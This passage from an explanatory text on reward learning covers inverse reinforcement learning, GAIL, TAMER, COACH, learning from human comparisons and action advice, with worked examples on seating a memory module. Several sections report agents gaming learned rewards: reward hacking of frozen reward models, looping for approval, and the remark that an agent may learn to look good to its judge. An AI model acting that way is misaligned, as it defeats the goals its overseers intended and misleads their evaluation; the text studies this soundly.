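Here f<sub>ζ</sub> is the total of each feature along the trajectory, θ contains the reward weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of the numerator over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

This formula describes a *noisily rational* demonstrator, also called Boltzmann-rational, who usually chooses well but sometimes makes mistakes. Mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. Two trajectories with the same reward are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

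Suppose that an operator has three ways to seat the memory module, and that the features are the number of movements, counted in tens, and the number of hard presses:

| Trajectory | Movements (tens) | Hard presses | Share of recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 8 | 0 | 70% |
| Quick | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Clumsy | 8 | 1 | 10% |

The algorithm looks for the weights that make these recordings most likely. It compares the average features in the recordings with the averages predicted from the current weights, then raises the weight of any feature the prediction underestimates and lowers the weight of any it overestimates. With both weights at zero, all three trajectories are equally likely, so the predicted averages are 67 movements and 0.67 hard presses, compared with 72 and 0.3 in the recordings. The first update therefore penalises hard presses but rewards extra movements, as if the operator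 preferred to take longer.

Later updates correct this. Once the penalty on hard presses is large enough, the model predicts too many long, gentle insertions, and the weight on movements falls below zero. The weights settle at about −0.17 for ten movements and −1.95 for a hard press, at which point the model reproduces the 70%, 20% and 10% shares exactly. On this estimate, the operator would accept about 112 extra movements to avoid one hard press.

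A real task has too many trajectories to list. Ziebart and colleagues therefore work backwards from the end of the task to find the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to find how often the model visits each state. Their method handles actions with random outcomes only approximately. Later work replaced this approximation with *maximum causal entropy* IRL. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation at the time.

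Assuming that the demonstrations are noisy removes some of the ambiguity. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a constant reward can explain any optimal behaviour, but not in the maximum-entropy framework. In the example, zero weights would make the three trajectories equally likely, which does not match the recordings. But all three trajectories end with a seated module, so the recordings contain no information about the value of seating it. If the algorithm leaves that value at zero, even the gentle insertion has a reward of −1.39, and an arm that could put the module on a tray for a reward of 0 would do that instead.

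The same recordings can also imply different rewards, depending on where the designer assumes noise enters the demonstrator's choices. Ziebart and colleagues compare their model with one in which the demonstrator makes a noisy choice at each junction. If three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch, their model gives each route a third of the probability, while the junction-by-junction model gives the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each.

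### The training loop and its cost

Most IRL algorithms estimate a reward, train a policy on it, compare the policy's behaviour with the demonstrations, revise the estimate, and repeat. After recording the demonstrations, the person has no more work to do, apart from any final inspection. But the agent still has to try out each policy in the environment or a simulator, unless it already has a model of how its actions change the state.

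Inverse reinforcement learning can take an enormous amount of practice. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) say the standard approach turns the relatively easy problem of imitation into a hard reinforcement learning problem that the agent must solve repeatedly. They prove that in the worst case, even getting within half of the best possible return takes a number of interactions that grows like |A|<sup>T</sup>, where |A| is the number of actions and T is the length of the task. With four actions, |A|<sup>T</sup> is about a million for a 10-step task and a trillion for a 20-step one.

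Exploration is not always necessary. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) presents an IRL algorithm that is provably sample-efficient in the offline setting, where the learner works only from existing data. This is compatible with the finding by Simchowitz and colleagues that recordings alone cannot always prevent error from growing exponentially when actions are continuous.

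### Generative adversarial imitation

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why a learner should recover a reward if its goal is to act like the expert. They studied a policy's *occupancy measure*, which is how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. They proved that running maximum-causal-entropy IRL and then training on the resulting reward is equivalent to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's, so a learner can match the expert's occupancy measure directly without first recovering a reward.

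Their algorithm, GAIL, trains a policy alongside a classifier called the discriminator. The discriminator receives pairs of states and actions and estimates the probability D that a pair came from the learner and not from the expert. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner makes some attempts with its current policy.
2. The discriminator takes one training step towards telling the learner's pairs from the expert's.
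3. The policy takes one step towards actions that the discriminator attributes to the expert, with −log D as the reward.

For example, a movement with D = 0.9 receives a reward of 0.1, while one with D = 0.1 receives 2.3. This method requires less training because it updates the policy only once per round, whereas older methods trained it fully on every guess at the reward.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from policies trained on the true reward. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on a simple reaching task.

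GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice in the environment, about as much as the experts needed to learn from the true reward. Ho and Ermon contrast this with DAgger, where the learner can ask the expert for the right action instead of finding it by random exploration. They expected that combining expert interaction with a good model of the environment would eventually require the least expert data and the least practice.

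The shortcut also loses much of what makes a reward useful. If the learner matches the expert exactly, the best discriminator outputs D = 0.5 in every state they visit. Every action then earns the same reward, which can't be used to train another robot. And because GAIL aims to reproduce the expert's behaviour, it has the same performance ceiling as behavioural cloning.

### Starting from the demonstrator's states

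Swamy and colleagues still infer a reward but reduce the exploration needed. Demonstrations show which states a competent policy passes through, so their algorithms start many practice attempts from those states. One algorithm works backwards through the task. In the memory module example, it would first start the arm with the module almost seated and learn the last push, then start one step earlier and learn the movement before it. The number of interactions in each stage is proportional to T³|A|², which is far smaller than |A|<sup>T</sup> for long tasks.

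The disadvantage is that the learner practises from the expert's states and may later reach different ones. In the worst case, its loss grows with the square of the horizon, as in behavioural cloning, whereas in ordinary IRL it grows linearly. Practice still gives the learner an advantage over cloning in many tasks, because it can take its own weaknesses into account. Swamy and colleagues describe a track with three rows, where the expert stays in the middle and only the bottom row is bad. If the learner tends to slip down one row on its second step, it does better to move up on the first than to copy the expert and stay in the middle, as cloning would.

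Their practical algorithm, FILTER, starts some attempts from the expert's states and others from the normal starting point. It found good policies faster than a strong version of GAIL on four of five simulated tasks. With the 25 demonstrations they provided, simple cloning would have matched the expert on the walking tasks, so they made these tasks harder by sometimes replacing the policy's action with a random one. The benefits of IRL were therefore clearest when random actions pushed the learner off the recorded path.

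FILTER must also be able to start from any state the expert visited. Most simulators allow this, but Swamy and colleagues say it is unclear how to do it in the real world. With a physical arm, somebody might have to wedge the module halfway into the slot before each attempt, so human work would continue after the demonstrations were recorded.

### Does an inferred reward transfer?

The main argument for learning a reward is that it describes what the person wants, while a policy describes only what to do in familiar situations. Ziebart and colleagues provide some real-world evidence. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks and learned one set of weights for features such as road type, speed and turns. Each trip had its own destination, so a driver might turn left at a junction on one trip and right on the next. Copying the turns while ignoring the destination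 would fail, but the learned weights can be used to plan a route to anywhere in the city.

On 7,403 trips withheld from training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%, and the junction-by-junction noise model gave 77.3%. The rewards transferred to new destinations, but the city, the drivers and the features stayed the same, so the experiment provides little evidence about transfer to another city or a different kind of vehicle.

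An inferred reward can also let the arm outperform the operator, whose skill limits what imitation can achieve. With the weights from the three-trajectory example, an arm that maximised the reward would always be gentle, while the operator was gentle 70% of the time. If the arm found an insertion with 40 movements and no hard presses, it would score −0.69, better than anything the operator did. These gains are real only if the inferred reward is right, because the arm is departing from what the operator demonstrated.

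### Preferences and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never establish the reward if the demonstrator may be irrational. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function, and a *planner* that turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. The learner sees only the resulting policy, and many pairs produce the same one:

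- The person is fully rational in the short term and gets a reward of 1 for each action they happen to take.
- The person has no preferences and follows the policy regardless.
- The person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and always chooses the worst available action.

Any reward function fits any policy with a suitable planner. This problem is worse than the ambiguity in the three-state example, because the learner may not be able to resolve it by watching the person in more environments. Without assumptions about the planner, the learner cannot rule out that maximising its inferred reward will cause at least half the largest possible loss.

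Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, as scientists do when many fit their data, doesn't help here. Any correct pair must contain enough information to reproduce the person's policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The absurd pairs above are barely more complex than the policy, since a very short program can build them from it. A realistic account of human desires and biases takes longer to write down. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length, so we can't use simplicity to tell even whether the person likes or dislikes an outcome. The argument is partly informal, since complexity depends on the programming language and they have to assume a "reasonable" one.

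IRL can still work in practice, because every algorithm described above assumes something about the demonstrator. If the operator is assumed to be noisily rational, for example, the fact that they rarely press hard means they do not want to damage the module. But the result shows that the demonstrations cannot justify this assumption, so the designer has to supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, and they think people must share many of them, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

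### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

An assumption can also be roughly right but wrong in detail, which researchers call *misspecification*. Skalse and Abate analyzed this theoretically in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and followed it with *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). A calculation with the memory module shows why the kind of mistake matters.

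In the maximum-entropy model, a more consistent operator looks the same as one with stronger preferences. Doubling both weights, for example, would make the operator's predicted choices more consistent, raising the share of gentle insertions from 70% to 91%. A learner that assumes the wrong level of consistency will therefore infer weights that are all too large or all too small by the same factor. This error is harmless because multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which policy is best.

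A mistake about the operator's patience is more serious. For example, the operator might be equally likely to finish quickly but scratch the contacts, or to take 50 steps longer and leave them clean. If the operator's discount factor is 0.97 per step, a clean module must be worth about 4.6 times as much as a scratched one to make up for the delay. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.99 will infer that it is worth only 1.65 times as much.

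Now the arm moves to a worn slot, where the careful method takes no longer than the quick one but succeeds only half the time. Under the operator's real values, the careful method is still better, by 2.3 to 1. Under the inferred values, it is worse, by 0.83 to 1, so the arm chooses the quick method and scratches the module. The learner could make this mistake even if it had explained the original recordings perfectly, because the error appears only when the reward is applied to a new situation.

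Systematic errors cause similar problems. The noise model treats mistakes as random, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people deviate from rationality in regular ways, and that repeated suboptimal actions distort the inference. If an operator always takes a roundabout path because of a badly placed screen, the algorithm will infer that extra movements carry little penalty. The bad habit that behavioural cloning would copy becomes part of the reward in IRL.

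One response is to model particular biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that uses Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences together with specific planning biases, such as short-sightedness. In the scratched-module example, the learner could infer the operator's patience from recordings with different delays if it treated patience as unknown. This approach helps only with biases the designer thought to include.

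Another approach is to avoid committing to a single reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) works with sets of feasible rewards, while Bayesian IRL assigns each candidate reward a probability. An agent that keeps track of several plausible rewards can avoid actions that would be disastrous under any of them. But if the model of the demonstrator is wrong, the probabilities will be wrong too, and more data may only raise the probability of a wrong reward.

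### Active IRL: asking for the right demonstration

A learner that is uncertain about the reward can also choose which situations the person should demonstrate, an approach called *active IRL*. The idea goes back at least to *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2009), which *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Amin and Singh that, for optimal demonstrators, seeing the optimal policy in a sufficiently wide range of environments removes all ambiguity about the reward except its scale and starting level.

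Suppose that a Bayesian learner considers "success only" and "damage only" equally likely in the three-state task. A noisily rational operator would line up the module 73% of the time under either one, so the learner would still consider them equally likely after any number of further demonstrations of that task.

The learner can instead look for a situation in which the two rewards predict different behaviour. If the person can either seat the module or leave it on the tray, "success only" predicts seating 73% of the time and "damage only" predicts 50%. After five demonstrations in which the person seats the module, the probability of "success only" rises from 50% to 87%. The learner then updates its reward and policy and looks for the next informative situation.

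Active IRL moves the person's input into training, although the algorithm still uses that input to infer a reward. DAgger also queries the person during training, but about states that the learner reached, whereas active IRL can query any state where the answer would reveal something about the reward. In a variant, the agent works through a series of tasks, and the person demonstrates only after the agent does something surprisingly bad.

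Active IRL can avoid many redundant recordings, but someone has to stay available and set up each requested situation. It also relies on IRL's assumptions about the demonstrator. If operators seat the module every time because that is their routine, the learner will infer that they value success, and another demonstration won't correct that error.

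## Human scores and comparisons as the reward

Every method so far needs a person who can do the task, or at least show the right movement when the learner goes wrong. Judging takes less skill. An operator who cannot steer an arm with thirty joints can still see whether it seated the memory module, and which of two attempts went better. But when the operator presses an "approve" button, the press could be a reward for the agent to accumulate, a label on its last action, or a comment that it is doing better than before, and each interpretation leads to a different algorithm.

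### TAMER: predicting the trainer's approval

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent has no other reward. At each time step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It turns any key presses since the last step into a single number, h.
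2. If h is not zero, it compares h with the feedback that its model predicted and adjusts the model to reduce the error.
3. It observes the new state and predicts the feedback for each available action.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

The algorithm ignores silence, because the trainer may have looked away or may already be satisfied and have stopped.

People also react late. In Mountain Car, a game in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain momentum, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to label single actions. Knox and Stone therefore spread the credit for each key press over several actions, treating every moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds before the press as equally likely to be the one being judged. If the press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before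 that get 37.5% each.

TAMER considers only the immediate reward, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. Knox and Stone argue that this is enough because a good trainer considers an action's long-term effects before judging it. The trainer, rather than the algorithm, thus decides which early action deserves credit for a later success. The trainer also guides exploration, since repeated disapproval lowers an action's predicted reward until the agent tries another.

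Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. Knox and Stone expected the sessions to last about 15 minutes after some practice. By the third game, the agents averaged about 66 cleared lines per game. The fastest comparable learner without a trainer needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

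The advantage was smaller in Mountain Car, where 19 people trained agents. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm caught up with the average TAMER agent after about five attempts, and it did somewhat better than the agents trained by the five worst trainers. TAMER agents learn quickly at first, but the trainer's judgement limits how well they can eventually perform.

### COACH: feedback relative to the current policy

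TAMER's model assumes that an action in a given state deserves the same score whenever it occurs. Knox and Stone suspected this was wrong, because trainers probably raise their standards as the agent improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested the assumption with a virtual dog.

Participants had to teach the dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing a forbidden area. After every step, they moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels that ranged from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two episodes, it was "bad" and walked through the forbidden area, "alright" and took a detour, or "good" and took the shortest permitted route. In the third episode, every participant saw the detour. The table gives the scores for its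 first step, which was identical for everyone:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the bad dog tended to reward the step, and the others tended to punish it. The scores after "alright" and "good" behaviour did not differ significantly.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than what the agent would normally do:

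$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Suppose that when the memory module is slightly off-centre, pressing at once has an action value of 0.1, wiggling the module has 0.5 and lining it up has 0.9. If the arm nearly always presses at once, wiggling has an advantage of about 0.4, so the operator should approve of it. Once the arm nearly always lines the module up, the advantage of wiggling falls to about −0.4, and the operator should disapprove of it. Lining the module up then has an advantage near zero, so the operator can stop commenting on it.

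The dog experiment only partly supports this interpretation. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, yet participants gave it an average score of −18.3. They probably judged the dog against the goal they had in mind as well as its past behaviour.

The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Actor-critic algorithms normally learn both a policy and a value function, and they use the value function to estimate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. COACH uses the person's feedback f in place of that estimate and changes the policy's weights θ directly:

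$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, f \, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}$$

Here α is the step size. Approval makes the action more likely, disapproval makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by π(a|s) compensates for common actions receiving feedback more often. If the feedback equals the advantage, this update converges to a policy that no small change can improve.

COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. TAMER learned three of them but failed at the two that required combining simpler behaviours, and it tended to forget. In one demonstration, the trainer gave TAMER many quick approvals for staying still near a ball, then later a single approval for the same thing, and the robot drove off. If TAMER's model predicts a score of 5 for staying and 3 for moving, a new score of 1 lowers the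 prediction for staying, even though the trainer meant it as praise. With COACH, any approval strengthens the action. The trainer was one of the researchers, so the comparison shows little about what a novice would achieve.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to agents that learn from raw pixels in the game Minecraft. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can behave sub-optimally whether the feedback is about the policy, the reward or the advantage. They proved that a variant, E-COACH, converges in all three cases.

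### How approval can reward going in circles

People approve more than they disapprove, so an agent that treats approval as an ordinary reward and maximises the discounted return can get more reward by repeating a loop than by finishing the task. Knox and Stone identify this "positive circuits" problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

Suppose an operator gives the arm a reward of 1 whenever it moves the module closer to the slot and no reward when it backs away. Five movements would seat the module and end the attempt, for a return of 4.9 with a discount factor of 0.99. With the same discount factor, moving one step closer and one step back forever has a return of about 50. With a discount factor of 0.5, finishing has a return of 1.9 and the loop only 1.3. In this example, the arm finishes only if the discount factor is below about 0.86.

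Knox and Stone found that tasks with a goal and a definite end require heavy discounting of human reward. But an agent that discounts heavily can't plan far ahead, so it depends on the trainer to judge each small step correctly.

Another remedy is to start a new attempt as soon as the module is in place, so that the task has no end and finishing an attempt no longer cuts off future approval. Knox and Stone (2014) showed that this change reduces the problem and in some cases solves it. It let their algorithm VI-TAMER learn successfully from human reward while taking the distant future into account, which they say no earlier algorithm had done. VI-TAMER updates its value estimates for every state equally often. In *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, Knox and Stone instead updated states near the agent more often, and found that the excess of positive feedback then caused problems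 even in tasks without an end.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

TAMER and COACH learn only while somebody gives feedback, which is impractical if an agent needs thousands of hours of experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead trained a reward model on a small number of human judgements, then trained the agent on the rewards the model predicted. They asked people to compare two clips of the agent's behaviour rather than score each one, because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing.

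Training starts with comparisons of clips from an untrained policy. Three processes then run side by side:

1. The agent practises, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to earn more of the reward that the model predicts.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour. A person chooses the better clip, calls a tie, or says that the two can't be compared.
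3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the answers so far.

To train a reward on choices, the algorithm needs a formula that connects the two. Christiano and colleagues used the *Bradley-Terry model*, which has the same form as the noisily rational demonstrator in maximum entropy IRL. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model predicts for two clips, the probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

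$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the model gives a smooth insertion a total of 2 and a jerky one a total of 1, it predicts a 73% chance that the operator will choose the smooth one. Training uses the log loss, which is 0.31 if the operator chooses the smooth insertion and 1.31 if they choose the jerky one. Choosing the jerky one pushes the two totals closer together or reverses their order.

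People also press the wrong key. To allow for this, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random. If the two clips' total predicted rewards differ by 10, this assumption raises the predicted probability that a person picks the worse clip from almost zero to 5%. An accidental press then produces a loss of about 3 instead of 10, so it distorts the model less.

The formula depends only on differences between totals. Adding 1 to the reward of every step would leave the predictions unchanged, since both clips in a pair have the same length. But such a shift can change the best policy if the agent can end an attempt early, as the positive circuits example shows. Christiano and colleagues centred the predicted rewards on zero. They also removed variable-length attempts from their tasks, mainly because an early ending could itself reveal what the task was.

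"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used three reward models to choose which pairs of clips of the agent's behavior people would compare, picking the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

### What the comparisons achieved

With 700 human comparisons, the agents nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed in seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons per game. The agents learned substantially in most games but failed to beat the first level of Qbert. People spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task giving feedback, which covered less than 1% of the agent's experience.

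Human judgement sometimes gave a better reward than the game's own score. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it seldom scores. The human judges favoured any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their judgements outperformed one trained on the game's score with the same type of algorithm. These human results come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

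Christiano and colleagues also taught behaviours that had no existing reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. This is a clear case for evaluative feedback over demonstration, because few people could steer such a robot through a backflip but almost anyone can recognise one.

Researchers later tried to learn more from each label. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites several examples, including PEBBLE, which begins with unsupervised practice and relabels stored experience, and SURF, which uses semi-supervised learning and data augmentation. Researchers also applied the approach to summarising text and to training language models to follow instructions.

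### Asking every question before training

Christiano and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to isolating the effect of when comparisons are collected. In the normal version of their algorithm, comparisons arrive throughout training. In the altered version, which they call "no online queries", all comparisons come from the beginning of training. Both versions use the same form of input and fit a reward model to it in the same way.

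A program supplied the labels by choosing whichever clip had the higher true reward, so fatigue and changing human standards cannot explain the result. The robotics experiments used 700 labels and averaged five runs. The Atari experiments used 5,500 labels and averaged three runs, although their pretraining stage had only 5,000 labels.

Collecting all the feedback in advance worked poorly. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised it sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but never to score, so they repeated the same extremely long rally. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

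The explanation is distribution shift. An untrained Pong player misses most balls, so early clips mainly show the difference between missing the ball and hitting it. A reward model can predict human choices between these clips well by rewarding every hit, without learning how to win a point. That reward is useful at first, but once the agent returns every ball, the reward must also distinguish winning shots from safe returns, and the early comparisons contain almost no information about that difference.

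The same could happen with the memory module. Early clips would show the arm waving the module, and the operator would prefer clips in which it ended closer to the slot. The model might then give a high reward for closeness alone, and the arm could learn to hold the module against the outside of the slot. Comparing that behaviour with a real insertion would correct the model, but the early policy would produce neither.

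DAgger addresses a similar problem in imitation learning, where labels on the learner's own states also matter. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because the agent searches for behaviour with a high predicted reward. If the reward model overrates one strange movement among thousands, training will steer the policy towards it.

The experiment changes both the timing of the questions and the content of the clips. This is largely unavoidable, because later questions are useful precisely when they cover behaviour that did not exist earlier. The experiment therefore does not show whether a sufficiently varied collection of clips, gathered from other policies before training, would work as well.

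### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons provide little information at the start of training if random behaviour makes no progress, because all the clips look equally bad. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) therefore first trained their agent to imitate demonstrations by an expert player. The agent then practised using a reward model trained on comparisons of its own clips, while an extra term in its loss kept favouring the expert's actions in the recorded states. In some versions, the researchers also generated comparisons automatically by assuming that an expert's clip was better than one from the early agent.

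They tested nine Atari games with up to 6,800 comparisons each, again mostly generated by a program. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are rare, agents made progress only when demonstrations were added to the comparisons. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

Combining demonstrations with comparisons also beat pure imitation in most games. Ibarz and colleagues report that it did better in seven of nine games in their summary, and in all but Private Eye in their detailed results. Comparisons let the agent outperform the expert demonstrator in Pong, where the expert lost by 8 points on average and the agent won by 19, and in Enduro, where the agent scored about 1,200 and the expert 641. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, the agent scored about 3,000, while the expert averaged over 33,000.

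Demonstrations can also hurt an agent's performance. The Enduro expert was fairly poor, and agents trained without the demonstrations did better. Gradually removing the imitation term helped in Enduro but hurt in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent relied on the expert's example.

Ibarz and colleagues also tested what happens when the feedback stops. They froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This agent did not do significantly better in any game than an agent whose reward model kept learning, even though its own reward model was fully trained from the start. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it found behaviours that earned high reward from the model but lowered the real score. This is called *reward hacking*.

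This adds to the result from Christiano and colleagues because the frozen model had learned from comparisons throughout an entire training run, so a lack of late clips was not the problem. Those clips came from an earlier agent, and the new agent found mistakes in the model that the earlier one had not exploited. With continuing feedback, a person can mark down such behaviour once it becomes common, and Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only with frozen models. However, a person can correct only what they recognise as bad, and an agent may also learn to look good to the person judging it.

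### When judges try to teach

When contractors replaced the program that labelled pairs in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, performance was similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. Simulated errors at that rate did little harm except in Montezuma's Revenge, so the error rate alone explains only part of the gap.

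The contractors also seem to have tried to help the agent learn. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, although the game does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Ibarz and colleagues found that this created "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating the approved movement and got no further.

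Such attempts can also succeed, as they did in Enduro in the earlier experiments. They fail when the agent can collect the encouragement without going on to finish the task, which is the same positive circuits problem, now in a learned reward model.

### Treating every kind of feedback as a choice

Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections can all provide evidence about the same reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one formula for interpreting them. They assume that a person who gives feedback is choosing from a set of options, C, even if nobody has listed the options. A *grounding function*, ψ, translates each option into a robot trajectory. If r is the reward for a trajectory, the probability of choosing option c is

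$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}}$$

where a higher β means a more consistent person. With two clips as the options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. With every possible trajectory as an option, it is the maximum entropy model of a demonstrator.

| Feedback | Assumed options | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The chosen clip |
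| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | The trajectory shown |
| Physical correction | Every possible push | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switching the robot off | Switch off or do nothing | Staying still from then on, or the planned path |
| Approval or disapproval | The two signals | What the robot did, or what the person expected |

The last row fits the dog experiment, since it treats feedback as relative to an expectation.

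The operator in the earlier example could insert the module gently in 80 movements, quickly in 40 movements with a hard press, or clumsily in 80 movements with a hard press. In this example, the arm assigns equal probability to two possible rewards. The "careful" reward subtracts 2 for a hard press, regardless of speed. The "fast" reward subtracts 0.5 for every ten movements, regardless of hard presses. β is 1.

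If the operator demonstrates the gentle insertion, the probability of "careful" rises from 50% to 88%. If the operator instead compares two insertions and chooses gentle over clumsy, it rises only to 64%, because both take equally long and so score the same under "fast". Choosing gentle over quick raises it to 88%, the same as the demonstration. If the demonstration and the comparison with clumsy are independent evidence, multiplying their likelihoods raises the probability to 93%.

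The arm can also use such calculations to decide which kind of feedback to request. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later for refining its estimate. Ibarz and colleagues had chosen the same order by hand.

The results depend on what options the operator had, and the robot usually has to guess them. If the operator's joystick is too slow for the quick insertion, the only real options are the gentle and clumsy ones, so the demonstration justifies a probability of 64% instead of 88%. A robot that wrongly includes the quick insertion among the options will interpret a limit of the joystick as a preference. Approval and disapproval raise a similar difficulty, because the robot can't observe the trajectory the person expected.

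The independence assumption can also fail, because a person who switches the arm off has chosen not to push it onto a better path, and that choice is evidence about the reward. Jeon and colleagues suggest modelling it as a further choice between types of feedback. They accept that their formula won't cover every type of feedback, and warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

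Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments with contractors revealed a more basic problem with the formula, which assumes that people tend to choose the option with the higher intended reward. Someone may instead prefer a clip because it shows promising exploration, which they think will help the agent learn. Under the formula, this choice counts as a preference for the behaviour itself.

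## Advice, subgoals and other hints during training

The contractors who labelled Atari clips wanted to tell the agent where to explore, but they could only choose the better of two clips. Other kinds of input let a person give such hints directly, for example by naming an action, marking a move as wrong or setting an intermediate goal. The agent stays in control and usually has a reward of its own, such as the 1 it gets when the success classifier detects that a memory module is seated. The harm a bad hint does depends mostly on which part of the algorithm it changes and whether the agent's own reward can still correct its effect.

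### Action advice on a budget

In action advice, a teacher names an action for the current state and the agent takes it. The agent then updates its action values from the reward that follows, as it would after any other action. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, compare advice to lucky exploration. If an operator wrongly tells the arm to press while the module is crooked, the module jams, the attempt earns no reward, and the arm learns that pressing in that state has a low value. The bad advice may damage the slot, but the arm does not learn to copy it.

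A teacher has limited patience, so Torrey and Taylor allowed only a fixed number of pieces of advice. They define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst action values, according to the teacher:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

When the module is slightly off-centre and the three available actions have values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the importance is 0.8. While the arm is still moving through open air, every action might have a value between 0.84 and 0.86. The importance is then 0.02, and advice would be wasted. They compared four ways to spend the budget:

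- *Early advising* gives advice in every state until the budget runs out.
- *Importance advising* saves it for states above a chosen importance threshold.
- *Mistake correcting* requires the student to announce its next action, and the teacher responds only if the state is important and the action is wrong.
- *Predictive advising* does the same without the announcement, by predicting the student's action from its past behaviour.

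Torrey and Taylor used programs as both teachers and students. In Pac-Man, the teacher could give up to 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Importance advising was usually a little better than early advising, and mistake correcting was better still. Predictive advising came close to mistake correcting when the predictions were good, but fell slightly behind importance advising when only 61% of them were right. They tried ten thresholds for each pair of teacher and student and reported the best, which somewhat favours the three methods that use a threshold.

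Some teachers observed the game through features that limited them to about 2,600 points, while their students had better features and could reach 3,800. Mistake correcting and predictive advising still helped these students learn faster, and the students eventually outperformed their teachers. An imitation learner could not have outperformed its teacher by copying the same actions.

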